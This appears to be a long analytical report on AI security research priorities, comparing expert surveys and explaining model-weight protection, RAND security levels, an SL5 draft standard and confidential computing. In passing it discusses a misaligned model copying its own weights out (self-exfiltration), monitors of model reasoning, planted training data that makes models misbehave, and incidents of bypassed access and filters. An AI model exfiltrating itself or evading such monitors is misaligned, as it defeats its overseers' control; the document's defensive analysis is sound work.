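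A high importance score doesn't mean that one more person would do much good, because the statement assumes that someone has already solved the problem and companies have adopted the solution. The bar for severe harm is also fairly low, so work that would prevent one very expensive computer failure and work that would prevent human extinction could both get a five.

The survey's "promise" score is the average importance multiplied by the average tractability, so it can't exceed 25. It leaves out neglectedness, since neither statement asks how many people already do the work. These are the scores closest to the four areas, with ranks among the 76 areas that had enough ratings:

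| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 | 9 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 | 4 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 | 7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31 | 4 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 | 4 |
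| Preventing self-exfiltration | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 58 | 4 |

Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights out of the company. All four areas that deal with protecting weights score at least as high as control on importance but lower on tractability.

Respondents rated only the categories they had chosen, so the table compares the opinions of different groups. Comparisons within a category are safer, because the same few people probably rated everything in it. Control ranked first of the five areas in the robustness category on both importance and tractability. Weight security was in a category on cybersecurity for AI models, where measuring the cyber threats that advanced models pose scored 4.25 on tractability and no other area scored above 3.25. Its raters apparently thought $10 million would do much more for measuring those threats than for protecting models.

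### What four ratings can support

Two different answers would have put weight security ahead of control. If one respondent had scored the tractability of control two points lower, its average tractability would have fallen from 4.25 to 3.75 and its promise from 17.0 to 15.0, moving it from 15th place to a tie for 27th. If one respondent had also scored the tractability of weight security two points higher, the promise of weight security would have risen to 16.9.

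The score for overseeing agents is more reliable, since it rests on nine ratings that agree unusually closely. The same two-point drop from one respondent would move it only from fourth place to fifth. O'Brien and colleagues note that this area overlaps with AI control, so its score is better evidence for control than control's own score. The top of the ranking is no more reliable than the middle. The area in first place, forecasting which abilities appear as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

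The survey mainly invited researchers whose first-author papers it used as examples of each area, and more responses would not have fixed the problems with this method. People tend to think well of their own subject, and because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check how much this affected the scores. The method would also have missed most company security engineers, since they publish little. About half the respondents worked in universities, and only one gave a government body as their main affiliation. The paper describes its results as directional.

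### Safety cases and reasoning traces

Safety cases appear in the list of 105 areas only in the description of control, which includes "building safety cases for control tools". A rating of control therefore covers only safety cases for control, and only as one item among several. Auditing is the closest separate area, but no area in its category, accountability, received enough ratings to count.

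No area covers the faithfulness or readability of a model's written reasoning. The closest is explainability, which scored 4.00 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, but it includes every method of finding out why a model gave a particular output.

The questionnaire left these subjects out, so the gaps don't show that experts ranked them low. They don't show neglect either, since many people may be working on a subject that a questionnaire omits. O'Brien and colleagues drew on a 2024 literature review and settled their list of research directions with about 15 experts that autumn, when models that reason at length before answering were new. They acknowledge that reasoning models raised further challenges soon afterwards, and respondents suggested 16 directions that the list had missed.

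Readable reasoning has since appeared in at least one prominent agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which updates the 2025 Singapore Consensus after a second conference and has more than 100 contributors. It lists keeping chains of thought "honest and human-readable", so that people can monitor them, among the research directions that experts judge most urgent. But this is one of six unranked directions under a single heading, loss of control. Its inclusion shows that many experts want the work done, but not that they would choose it over control or weight security if they could fund only one.

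### The 2026 security priorities

Gekker and colleagues covered only security, but in more detail. Interviews with five experts produced an initial list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then estimated the effort each would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work. The final list had 68 projects.

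The study converted importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. A five counts ten times as much as a four, so a project's average depends mostly on how many fives it received. Confidential computing, for example, averaged 42.73, which is what four fives and seven fours would produce.

Cost-effectiveness was the average importance divided by the average effort, then by the number of existing projects plus one. The added one stands for the new project, which gets an equal share of the credit. Effort includes organisational difficulty as well as money.

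The two lists look very different. The importance list below follows the published order, and the cost-effectiveness list follows the scores:

| | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage (46.89) | Hub for AI security resources (2.29) |
| 2 | Sharing information and incident reports (46.75) | Assessment and auditing protocols (1.74) |
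| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents (46.00) | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (1.27) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.73) | Incident response playbooks (1.00) |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code (41.00) | Risk management for agents (0.84) |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships (38.50) | Threat models of AI attacking its host (0.65) |
| 7 | Assessment and auditing protocols (36.83) | Incident reporting protocols (0.59) |
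| 8 | Tamper-proof module for weights (35.54) | AI security standards (0.54) |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties (35.20) | Analysis of AI's effects on society (0.53) |
| 10 | Risk management for agents (33.14) | Standard taxonomy (0.51) |

Two of the ten projects ranked most important would protect weights directly, and the one ranked first would try to discourage states from stealing them. But confidential computing scores 0.02 for cost-effectiveness and the tamper-proof module 0.03, the two lowest of the 20 published scores. Auditing does well on both importance and cost-effectiveness. Readers of the summary could easily miss this, because the published cost-effectiveness list omits auditing and puts government background checks, 11th by score, in tenth place.

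Confidential computing scores slightly higher than auditing on importance but nearly 90 times lower on cost-effectiveness, so the whole gap comes from the effort required and the amount of existing work. The score tables don't show how much each contributes. Gekker and colleagues report that the number of existing efforts had the least influence on the results, which suggests that difficulty matters more here than crowding. Crowding may still contribute, since large cloud companies and chip makers already work on confidential computing.

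The importance scores are about as sensitive to a single rating as those in the survey. With no more than 14 raters, changing one rating from four to five adds at least 6.4 points, which would move the tamper-proof module from eighth place to fifth or higher. The gap in cost-effectiveness between weight protection and auditing is far too large to come from one changed rating, though the effort estimates come from only seven people.

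Dividing by effort also favours small jobs. The resource hub comes first even though its importance score, 8.75, is the lowest of the 20. Someone with a few free months could sensibly build it, but the field needs only one. A funder with $50 million could pay for several of the cheap projects and still have most of the money left. The importance list is more useful for deciding how to spend the rest.

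Two projects that the study labels "AI Control" score 0.03 each, but they involve different work from the AI control research that scored 4.25 for tractability in the 2025 survey. One would set rules for how agents interact with the outside world, and the other would provide proofs that a misaligned AI cannot take certain actions. Formal verification of AI systems scored only 3.09 for tractability in the same survey. The 0.03 scores are therefore of little use to someone who wants to test monitoring protocols in simulated workplaces.

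### Commercial interests in the 2026 study

*AI Security Priorities* discloses at the start that some of its authors could profit from its recommendations. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits the security of AI systems. Lahav and Nevo founded the company and own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that develops tools for monitoring agents.

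Several of the paper's co-authors work at RAND, which had the paper independently reviewed to offset these interests. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect. They saw the full disclosure and had to judge whether the method could systematically favour the companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Reviewers can catch a slanted question or an inflated claim this way, but they can't determine how the same projects would have scored at a workshop someone else had designed.

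The business interests matter most for auditing and red-teaming, which rank second and third by cost-effectiveness, because Irregular sells both. They matter less for the two projects that would use hardware to protect weights, since neither company's disclosed business is in that hardware. A funder might therefore want a second opinion on auditing before relying on its score, particularly because the survey had too few ratings to provide one.

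### Why small sums do little for weight security

This is largely because weight protection has to be nearly complete before it stops a capable thief. Confidential computing, which shields weights inside a processor while the model runs, depends on dozens of components. According to Gekker and colleagues, a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A grant that secures half of those components may only slightly lengthen an attacker's search for a flaw.

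Hardware is also slow to develop. The tamper-proof module would store the weights and run the model inside one sealed device, so it needs a specialised chip and a casing that can resist attacks by the most capable states. Specialist firms estimate that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Even a project that was going well might not have a finished device by the end of the survey's two-year window.

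Funding an outside group has a further limitation, because only the companies that hold the weights can change how they store and use them. Microsoft is working with OpenAI on confidential computing, and Amazon with Anthropic. An independent team could design a better safeguard and then wait years for one of these companies to install it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend coordinated security programmes of more than $10 million over two to five years, and say government may have to make the large, long-term investments.

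Respondents still leaned slightly towards thinking that $10 million would help with weight security, which scored 3.25, and confidential computing, which scored 3.43, on a scale where 3 is neutral. Only access control and self-exfiltration scored below neutral, so "hard to advance with small sums" can overstate the result. Some useful parts of the work are also small enough for a small team to attempt. Gekker and colleagues suggest developing a common way to verify that different makers' protected chips are genuine and working properly, and testing how much confidential computing slows a model down.

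The $10 million yardstick is also a poor guide for someone choosing a job. It describes a new investment, while an engineer who joins a company's security team can use the budget and access the company already provides. That engineer could be very useful even if tractability at $10 million is low.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because some of the same people helped shape both. Sella Nevo, a senior author of the 2026 study, led the work that the survey used as its example of research on weight security, and the survey mainly invited each example's first author. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research co-wrote the 2026 study and gave feedback on the survey. This overlap doesn't make either result wrong.

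### Possible disagreement in 2026

No 2026 ranking found so far contradicts these results on weight security. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts, far more than either study did, but to prioritise risks rather than areas of research. Even a perfect ranking of risks would not show which work reduces the worst ones at the lowest cost.

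Casper and colleagues point out, however, that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless companies have stronger reasons to adopt them. This could change how someone uses the rankings. If the same is true of weight security, a customer, insurer or regulator who insists on existing protections may achieve more than another researcher.

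They also cite estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability measured. If that gap persists, preventing a theft may delay a thief's access to a given level of capability by less than a year, because a comparable model will then be free to download. This is a reason to doubt the high importance scores for weight security, but a weaker one for anyone who shares Hobbhahn's expectations, since a few months' delay could matter a great deal if the stolen model were the first that could replace a top AI researcher.

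## Protecting model weights from theft

To protect model weights, a company has to decide which ones to protect and from whom, choose a matching level of security, restrict access, and then test whether the protection works. Heavy protection is not worthwhile for every model, particularly if a comparable one will soon be free to download. Much of the vocabulary for weight security comes from RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and national-security officials.

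### Deciding what to protect

A thief who has the weights can skip the training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using the stolen model would cost far less, which RAND put at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, or basic design, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

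Weights are easier to guard than the architecture or the training data. They can fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and a company can watch for it. Most people who use a model also need only its answers and don't have to read its weights. An engineer can remember an architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources that the company doesn't control.

Once a company has chosen a model to protect, it has to find every copy. RAND considers five settings: training, research on the finished model, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation on another organisation's computers. If researchers keep a copy on a poorly protected server, strong protection for the main copy achieves little. Once weights leak, they are almost impossible to recover. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time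 leaked irreversibly.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the effort they can put into one operation, and defined each security level by the class it should stop. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions, which the table summarises alongside an example of what each level adds:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Effort behind one operation | Example of an added measure |
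|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login and a record of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder |
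| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | Weights on a completely isolated network |

The budgets understate what states can do, because a state that has already found a way into widely used software can use it again at little extra cost. The cost of developing an attack from scratch is therefore a poor guide to which companies might face it. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. A company choosing between the two levels has to judge whether its model would be among the few targets a foreign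 government wants most.

To decide which defences each level needs, RAND listed 38 types of attack in nine categories, from running unauthorised code and using stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. RAND then generally placed the defence against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry it out. Eight of the attacks were probably feasible only for states, and a company with good ordinary security may have no defence against them.

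Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, because each can offer a separate route to the weights. RAND also recommends several independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing against an attack, two would fail together 1% of the time, four would fail once in 10,000 attacks, and eight once in 100 million. But those figures assume the layers fail independently. If one administrator can switch off every layer, and an attacker has a 1% chance of recruiting that person, the overall risk stays at least 1% however many layers the company adds.

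RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Public evidence can't settle this. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A funder should therefore treat the upper levels as informed judgements about what might work, and the lists of measures as a minimum, since a company could carry out every item on the SL4 list and still have a vulnerability that a capable state would find.

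RAND generally advises companies to get one security level working well before investing in the next, but to start early on work that takes years. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national-security community.

### Restricting access and testing the result

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless companies cut the number to perhaps a few dozen or fewer, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface eases this tradeoff by letting researchers question the model or train it further, but do nothing else, and never giving them a file of weights. Hundreds of people could then use the model, but very few could copy it. The interface has to be simple because each extra function could contain a flaw.

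At SL3, RAND also recommends requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, constantly monitoring for unusual activity, and running a programme to spot potential insider threats. These measures also hinder outsiders, because an attacker who takes over an employee's account looks much like a dishonest employee.

The tests become more demanding with each level. At SL2, outside reviewers examine the company's systems, and the company invites people to report flaws. At SL3, RAND wants a well-funded, elite outside team that can see the design and code and tests what an insider could do. At SL4, the team includes people with intelligence agency experience and tries to extract the weights by hand and with automated tools.

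A successful test attack reveals a security hole, but an unsuccessful one is weaker evidence of safety. Ten testers working for three months put in 2.5 person-years, while a state operation with 1,000 people working for two years puts in 2,000, or 800 times as much. The absence of known thefts isn't very reassuring either, because most intrusions by highly skilled groups go undiscovered for years. At the highest level, a company's confidence has to come largely from a design that limits the damage from a successful break-in.

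### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues published such a design in March 2026 as version 0.1 of a standard for SL5. It focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The design is mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing all of the company's AI research. Such a company may get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could cut the model off from the internet. The public can't reach any part of the isolated network, so a company that also wanted to sell access to the same model would need another, less protected copy elsewhere. RAND had likewise concluded that serving customers at SL5 needs more research.

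The isolated network can cover several data centres and offices. On each line between sites, the company installs two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Within this network, the weights stay in smaller, more tightly guarded networks called weight enclaves, each in a single facility. The company trains the model, runs it and studies its internal workings inside an enclave. Experiments designed by the model run outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges.

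Only signed code can run in an enclave. The company tests a program and then signs it cryptographically so that a machine can check that nobody has altered it since its approval. Researchers can't write and run code interactively in the enclave, although they can still do so elsewhere on the isolated network. This is a serious drawback for people whose work involves trying an idea on the weights, looking at the result and changing a line of code.

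The buildings would follow an adapted version of American standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would have shielding against electronic eavesdropping, no wireless devices, and double-door entrances that stop anyone from following a colleague inside. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and everyone else would need an escort.

Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a private-sector version of the long background form that American officials fill in for a security clearance. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and the employee's references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people have to approve any critical operation on the weights, and at least one must be from the highest level. This vetting is still weaker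 than the government's, because a company can use only sources that private employers may legally see.

The supply-chain rules cover counterfeit parts, hidden changes to equipment and dishonest suppliers. Companies would keep an inventory of suppliers, inspect critical hardware before use, with X-rays where necessary, and test a sample of AI chips to confirm that the security features work. They would also screen data from outside, since an attacker could plant text or images that make a model misbehave later. They would hold new data in a separate area until automated checks had cleared it, and people would review anything suspicious.

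Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available checks cannot reliably catch such planted content if the attacker is sophisticated. They also don't know whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance line against the most capable states, even with two encryption devices. Their other open questions include whether suitable chips will be available in time, whether state privacy laws, such as those in California and Illinois, allow enough monitoring of staff, and whether it means much for a company's own security chief to certify its buildings. The draft treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself as a kind of insider, but contains no measures specific to that threat yet.

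More research might improve the detection of planted data, but companies would need a change in law or an agreement with government to get better background information.

### The limit on outgoing data

Model weights are very large, while most of the data that needs to leave an enclave, such as answers and test results, is small. Thiergart and colleagues use this difference by limiting in hardware how fast data can leave. Even an attacker who controlled every computer in the enclave could not send data out through the network faster than this limit.

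The time needed to steal the weights this way is their size divided by the transfer rate. A terabyte is a million megabytes, so at 1 megabyte a second it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to transfer. At 10 kilobytes a second, it takes 100 times as long, or about 3.2 years.

The draft doesn't specify a limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and how much legitimate traffic has to leave the enclave. The table shows the trade-off for one terabyte of weights, assuming that each AI agent inside the enclave writes 50 tokens (short pieces of words) a second, that a token takes up about four bytes, and that everything the agents write leaves the enclave.

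| Limit per second | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Agents whose full output fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 11.6 days | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes | 116 days | 500 |
| 32 kilobytes | 1 year | 160 |
| 10 kilobytes | 3.2 years | 50 |

At the highest limit in the table, a thief might finish copying the weights before anyone noticed. The lowest limit would slow the theft so much that a comparable open-weight model would probably be free to download before the thief finished.

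The real margin can be smaller. A thief may settle for a compressed version of the model that works slightly less well, and if that version is a quarter of the size, the theft would take about nine and a half months instead of 3.2 years. Enclaves with copies of the same model also have to share one limit, because ten enclaves sending 10 kilobytes a second each could together leak the same terabyte in 116 days. But a thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out normal traffic, which people would notice, and keeping to a tenth of the allowance would make the theft take ten times as long.

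Ten kilobytes a second is well over 1,000 words a second, which is ample for human readers but would severely restrict a company running thousands of agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest summarising results before they leave the enclave, removing the models' written reasoning, or sending out only a broad plan for weaker models to carry out. If the reasoning were removed, a monitor outside the enclave could no longer read it, so a company that relied on such monitoring would have to run the monitor inside.

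The limit is hardest to combine with training one model at several sites. In ordinary distributed training, each site calculates changes to the weights and exchanges those changes with the other sites at every step. An exchange can include one number for each weight, so it may be as large as the model itself. At 10 kilobytes a second, exchanging one terabyte would take 3.2 years.

Under the draft, the company would have to carry such data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. In a speculative example from Thiergart and colleagues, sites train separately and combine their changes once a day, so a 100-day training run would allow only about 100 exchanges. They concede that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule. The company could instead train in one place, where the chips can communicate at full speed, but that facility would have to supply enough power and computing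 for the whole run.

When RAND asked experts about limits on outgoing data, some called them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate users. Others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. Part of the disagreement may come from different uses of the model. A team that wants a few test results can accept a slow connection much more easily than a service with millions of customers can.

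The limit also leaves several kinds of theft untouched:

- Someone could remove a storage device from the building, including one that the company uses to carry data between enclaves.
- A copy from outside the enclave would never pass through the limit.
- A rival could collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation, although the limit slows this down.
- A small model, or an important idea about how to train one, could leave quickly.

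The physical, staffing and access rules must handle most of these cases, so spending on a very strict limit would be a mistake if old copies of the weights are still on ordinary servers.

### Confidential computing and its gaps

Companies can encrypt weights when they are stored or sent over a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before using them. Someone who controls the computer might then be able to read them. Confidential computing protects the weights while the chip is using them.

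The processor sets aside an area of memory that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, cannot read. It then sends the owner of the weights cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. If the proof is valid, the owner releases the decryption key to the protected area. The processor decrypts the weights there, runs the model and encrypts anything sensitive before sending it elsewhere. Gekker and colleagues would use the same method to protect code and data.

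RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, and RAND made it part of SL4. In mid-2024, RAND called the technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want the protection built into the accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of a model's calculations, so that the weights are never readable in its host computer. The accelerator would run only signed code, encrypt its traffic with other accelerators and resist physical tampering.

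Current chips don't meet those requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely partly on a secure area in the host computer's main processor to protect memory and check code, so a flaw there could expose weights on the accelerator. Commercial chip makers also generally don't design their products to withstand physical attacks, which a state might carry out by getting someone into the building.

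A third gap is that an attacker who controls the order of approved operations might combine them in a way that leaks data, even if each is harmless on its own. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible solutions. A research design called Ascend-CC has the accelerator check the whole sequence and doesn't rely on the main processor. A company could instead join many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that those leak nothing, alone or together. It wouldn't have to wait for a chip maker, but its own engineers would have more work.

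Chip makers have to settle most security features before they finalise a design. A company that asks for a feature after the chip goes on sale has to wait for a later generation, which can take years. An outside researcher may therefore have more influence by working on a chip maker's next design than by finding another flaw in the current one.

### The sealed weight module

Banks and other organisations protect cryptographic keys with sealed devices called hardware security modules. The device uses a key to sign or decrypt data but is designed never to release the key itself. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI models. They would take in prompts and return answers, but their interface would have no command for exporting the weights. The tamper-proof secure weight module in Gekker and colleagues' ranking follows this idea.

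The module would add physical protection to confidential computing. With ordinary confidential computing, an attacker who has the machine may be able to probe its circuits. A sealed module could detect the intrusion and erase its contents. The SL5 draft also allows this response for accelerators.

The device is difficult to scale up because a cryptographic key is usually smaller than a page of text, while a frontier model can occupy terabytes and run on many accelerators at once. The makers would have to seal a very large unit or securely connect several sealed ones, then remove heat and repair broken parts without giving attackers a way in. Research requires more flexible access than answering prompts does, so a module that suited a finished model might be of little use for training the next one.

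### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead if a rival learned how it had trained the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge algorithmic insights, which include new model designs, training methods, and ways to make a finished model faster or more capable. They cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

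Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen training method may improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Using the method requires computing power, data and engineers, so training methods are most valuable to rival companies and well-funded states. Weights are also useful to groups that could never train a frontier model themselves.

Insights are hard to contain because the same training method may appear in code, an internal document, a slide and the memories of 30 people. It may also be very short. Participants in a 2025 workshop pointed out that someone could give away an important idea in a phone call or a conversation at a party. Ten pages of plain text take up about 30 kilobytes, which could be sent in three seconds under the strictest limit in the table above.

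Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 types of attack in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six are specific to insights and include risks from former employees and from people reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 participating experts were most worried about people, especially employees who accidentally say too much. They judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs because these exploit mistakes such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Basic precautions are therefore worth taking even at a company that could not stop an attack by a state.

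The five security levels for insights match the same classes of attacker, and each adds measures to those that protect weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At level 2, teams informally limit sensitive work to people who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and level 4 separates them cryptographically. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff can't work on the insights remotely, and they face travel restrictions and may even live on site.

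These rules conflict with how research works, because new ideas often come from combining different teams' results. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether some of the physical measures were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states. Both sides of the wider argument about productivity agreed that strong protection would be expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular company's ideas were valuable enough to justify it.

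A company can reasonably protect the two assets at different levels, for example weights at level 4 and insights at level 2. It can't neglect the weights, because a thief could work out some of the insights from them. It also has to consider how long an idea will stay secret anyway. If a rival is likely to discover a training method independently within months, restricting every researcher's travel and conversation to protect it may harm the company more than the theft would.

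## Who is missing from weight security

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly protected their weights well enough to deter most criminals but not a capable state. In December, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both companies at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security practices, as saying that the companies are "not even fully" at SL3. Neither article explains who did the assessments or what they tested, so readers can't tell which protections are missing.

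### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's account fits that rating. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, Gupta reports. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, so a company whose protections against insiders fall short would be just below SL3. Anthropic also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the level needed.

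Anthropic grades itself on its own scale of AI Safety Levels, whose "ASL-3" is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Its weight security was still at ASL-3 in August, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives, and cites RAND's SL4. But it has not committed to meeting its industry-wide recommendations if others don't, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It plans to complete "moonshot" research on stopping the best-resourced attackers by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. That deadline may be close, since METR's rough estimate for October 2026 was already about a doubling on well-specified tasks.

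Much less is public about the others. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance, which reveals nothing about its security level. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates its public and private meeting rooms. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These are sensible precautions against spies, but they don't show how well either company guards its servers.

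Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reports that Google DeepMind planned in 2025 to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. At that time, OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these plans often, so anyone choosing an employer or a grant should check the current versions. The reported assessments cover only Anthropic and OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

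Two break-ins in 2026 provide some further evidence, although neither was a theft of weights. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. These cases are weak evidence about theft, because someone who gets into one part of a company can't necessarily reach the weights. Anthropic's slow discovery is more worrying, because a company has to notice a patient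 thief before it can stop the theft.

Lack of research probably doesn't explain why companies have yet to pass SL3. RAND (2024) found that companies had not widely adopted any of its priority measures, though all were feasible within a year. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* set out 262 controls against 31 types of attack and estimated that a company could introduce them in 6 to 12 months. Introducing five to ten controls a week would take a lot of engineers but no scientific breakthrough.

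### Where proposals get stuck

Chaver describes progress in this field as a chain. A policy research organisation defines a problem and proposes a solution, engineers make the proposal usable, and companies adopt it by buying it or because a standard includes it or a law requires it. The chain has worked at least once for AI chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy promoted a way to verify where chips are, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned it, and Nvidia later developed it as a feature.

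Policy research on weight security is in good shape. Several organisations produce respected work and could employ more people. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cite RAND's security levels, though reaching the highest level is much harder.

Chaver considers engineering outside the AI companies the weakest area. The companies' own security teams mostly do urgent, short-term work, which leaves few people to develop and test defences that the companies may need in three years. She suggests three kinds of organisation to fill this gap: a nonprofit that releases its technology for anyone to use, a consultancy that builds prototypes to order, and a startup that sells finished products. A startup has to persuade customers to buy, which helps with adoption, but few customers today want anything close to SL5. A startup can still be useful if its product for today's market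 makes the eventual solution cheaper or better.

Adoption has gaps too. Companies have few places to meet and agree on common practice, and legislators have few technical standards ready to use. Someone has to turn "limit access to the weights" into a requirement that an engineer can implement and an auditor can check.

Because of these gaps, Chaver considers mid-career security engineers among the people most needed. She also lists engineers who know AI systems in depth, especially their infrastructure and hardware, and people who can write standards and persuade companies or officials to adopt them.

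She also wants people who can found and lead organisations, experts in mathematically proving that software is secure, and people who can attack a system as skilfully as a state would. Academic security researchers could help with the most secure designs, though she warns that their work can be hard to turn into something companies will adopt. She advises people to choose work that suits their background, and hopes that hardware specialists will develop security mechanisms for data centres instead of new monitoring software.

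Chaver calls her investigation "relatively shallow", and she doesn't report how long jobs stay vacant, what they pay or how good the rejected candidates are. Her list is therefore an informed funder's opinion rather than a measurement of the shortage. Hiring at the AI companies supports part of her list. Constantin reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for jobs monitoring its own staff. These hires suggest demand for people with national-security experience, but they don't show whether hardware engineers or standards writers are scarce.

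If she is right, new degree programmes won't help much before the end of the decade, because it takes graduates more than two years to become mid-career engineers. Teaching experienced security engineers about AI is probably faster, and Coefficient Giving has said it is interested in funding that. Specialising in one problem is somewhat risky, but Chaver thinks people could switch fairly easily if theirs proved intractable, since the techniques overlap.

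### Why companies may buy too little security

Training more engineers achieves little if companies don't create posts for them. Companies have a strong reason to stop criminals and competitors from stealing their weights, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have spent money on doing so. But they may not have enough reason to pay for SL4 or SL5. Many people expect companies to create the posts without government pressure because they would lose heavily if their weights were stolen, and this argument is only partly right. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) describes the argument and rejects it.

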